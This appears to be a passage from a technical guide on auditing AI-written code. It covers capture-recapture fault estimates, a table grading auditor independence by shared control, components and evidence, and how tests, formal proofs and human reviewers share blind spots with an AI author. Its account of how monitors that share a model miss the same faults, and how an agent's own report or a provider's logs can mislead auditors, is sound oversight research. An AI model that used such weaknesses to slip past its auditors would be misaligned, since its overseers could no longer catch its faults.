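Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimation, and proposed a correction based on experience with earlier inspections. Estimates can also be far too high when few faults appear on both lists. For these cases, Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) suggested switching to a different method in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*. The survey *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that capture-recapture had been evaluated many times but that more experience of using it in practice was needed.

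AI reviewers could make the underestimation worse. If four near-copies of one agent report almost the same faults, few faults will have been caught by only one reviewer, so a jackknife estimator will give a low estimate of how many remain. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI assistants, applies the two-reviewer estimator to AI-assisted review and concludes that two or three structured passes catch nearly all faults, on the evidence that later passes find little new. But reviewers with a shared blind spot would also stop finding new faults, however many were left.

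Capture–recapture is still useful as a warning. Shared blind spots usually push the estimate down, so a team that gets a high estimate from a reasonable number of shared finds has good reason to review the work again. A low estimate doesn't justify stopping, because the reviewers may have missed the same errors.

### Grading independence from a list of shared parts

A seeded test takes time, and an outside auditor may not have the system access needed to run one. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from what is known about how the audit is set up. It gives separate scores from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor, what technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify.

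| Score | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same management | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that outsiders can check for later changes |
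| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | No shared learned component, separate data | Records that secure hardware certifies as they are made |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. A regulator's own auditor would get a grade of 0 if it used the audited company's model and relied on the agent's account of its work. If a vendor doesn't disclose which model its product uses, the score for components can't exceed 1.

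This goes further than Sion and April's three kinds of independence because it also covers whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a genuine record may still be incomplete. For example, a correctly signed log that stops halfway through a file provides no evidence about the other half.

Their most striking figure needs careful reading. They describe an internal audit team that runs a second agent on the same model family and reads the provider's logs. This audit surfaces 5.9% of the faults that the audited agent missed and that leave a trace in those logs. The calculation has two steps:

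1. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a common cause. The second agent then catches 9.9% of what the first one missed.
2. They assume that the team reports 60% of what its agent catches, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%.

The paper makes clear that nobody measured these inputs. Varying the common share from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80% gives results between 2.0% and 15.7%. The figure illustrates how much damage a shared model could do, and a team should not quote it as a detection rate.

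Taking the lowest score can also give a higher grade to an audit that finds fewer faults. In the paper's own model, an audit with three scores of 2 finds 45.8% of missed faults in the worst case, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with scores of 1, 3 and 3, which gets a lower grade. The model also ignores false alarms.

More importantly, the score for shared components may not predict shared errors. Kohli's panel came from seven model families but provided only about two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose planting faults, having auditors at each level look for them, and checking whether the scores match the measured dependence. The study would include panels of at least three auditors, because pairwise results can't show whether the escape rate has a floor. Until someone runs it, the grades are most useful as a list of shared parts to investigate.

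### What tests, proofs and people share with an AI author

The top score for components requires checks that don't involve a language model. These checks share no weights with an AI author, but they can have other things in common with it.

| Check | What it may share with the author | How it could pass the double charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test suite | The specification, and the model if an agent wrote the tests | No test sends the same request twice |
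| Formal check | The formal statement of what the code should do | The statement doesn't cover repeated requests |
| Human reviewer | The specification, the documents and the agent's summary | The fault is subtle, or the summary is reassuring |

A test suite applies its rules the same way whatever the code looks like. In *From Prose to Properties*, a fixed checker detected all 553 seeded faults, while two versions of a language-model judge detected 342 and 319 from the same evidence. A checker can check only properties that someone has specified. If an agent doesn't know how an insurer divides a premium, it may write the wrong formula and then a test that expects the wrong answer. A test written by someone who knows the convention would catch the error, even if every AI reviewer found the code plausible.

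A formal check proves mathematically that a program has a stated property, which can cover inputs that no test tries. But a proof can be valid and still prove the wrong thing. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports on 12 small programming tasks. The researchers planted a defect in each task's verification package, for example by weakening the property or proving something about a different program. All 12 defective packages still passed the proof checker. An AI auditor that read the packages found ten of the defects at first and the other two after retries, and it didn't reject any of the 12 sound versions. The sample is small, but it suggests that a language model can catch errors that a proof checker can't, as well as the reverse.

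A human reviewer shares no software with the author, and Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a person who repeats a check as having no shared learned component, though they note that the person may still find the same faults hard. The person may also work from the same instructions, which can lead even very different judges to the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that a specialised decision model had made with high confidence and gave the same items to three language models. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation in the paper is that the shared criterion pointed all the judges to the same answer, in which case some of the "errors" may come from labels that don't follow the criterion. An incomplete checklist, or the author's explanation of why a change is safe, could likewise lead an engineer to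 the same mistake as the AI reviewers.

The team can test this with the faults it has already planted. It can run its test suite on them and ask engineers to review a sample without seeing the AI reviewers' comments. It can then add one column for the test suite and one for the engineers to its table of misses, and calculate φ in the same way.
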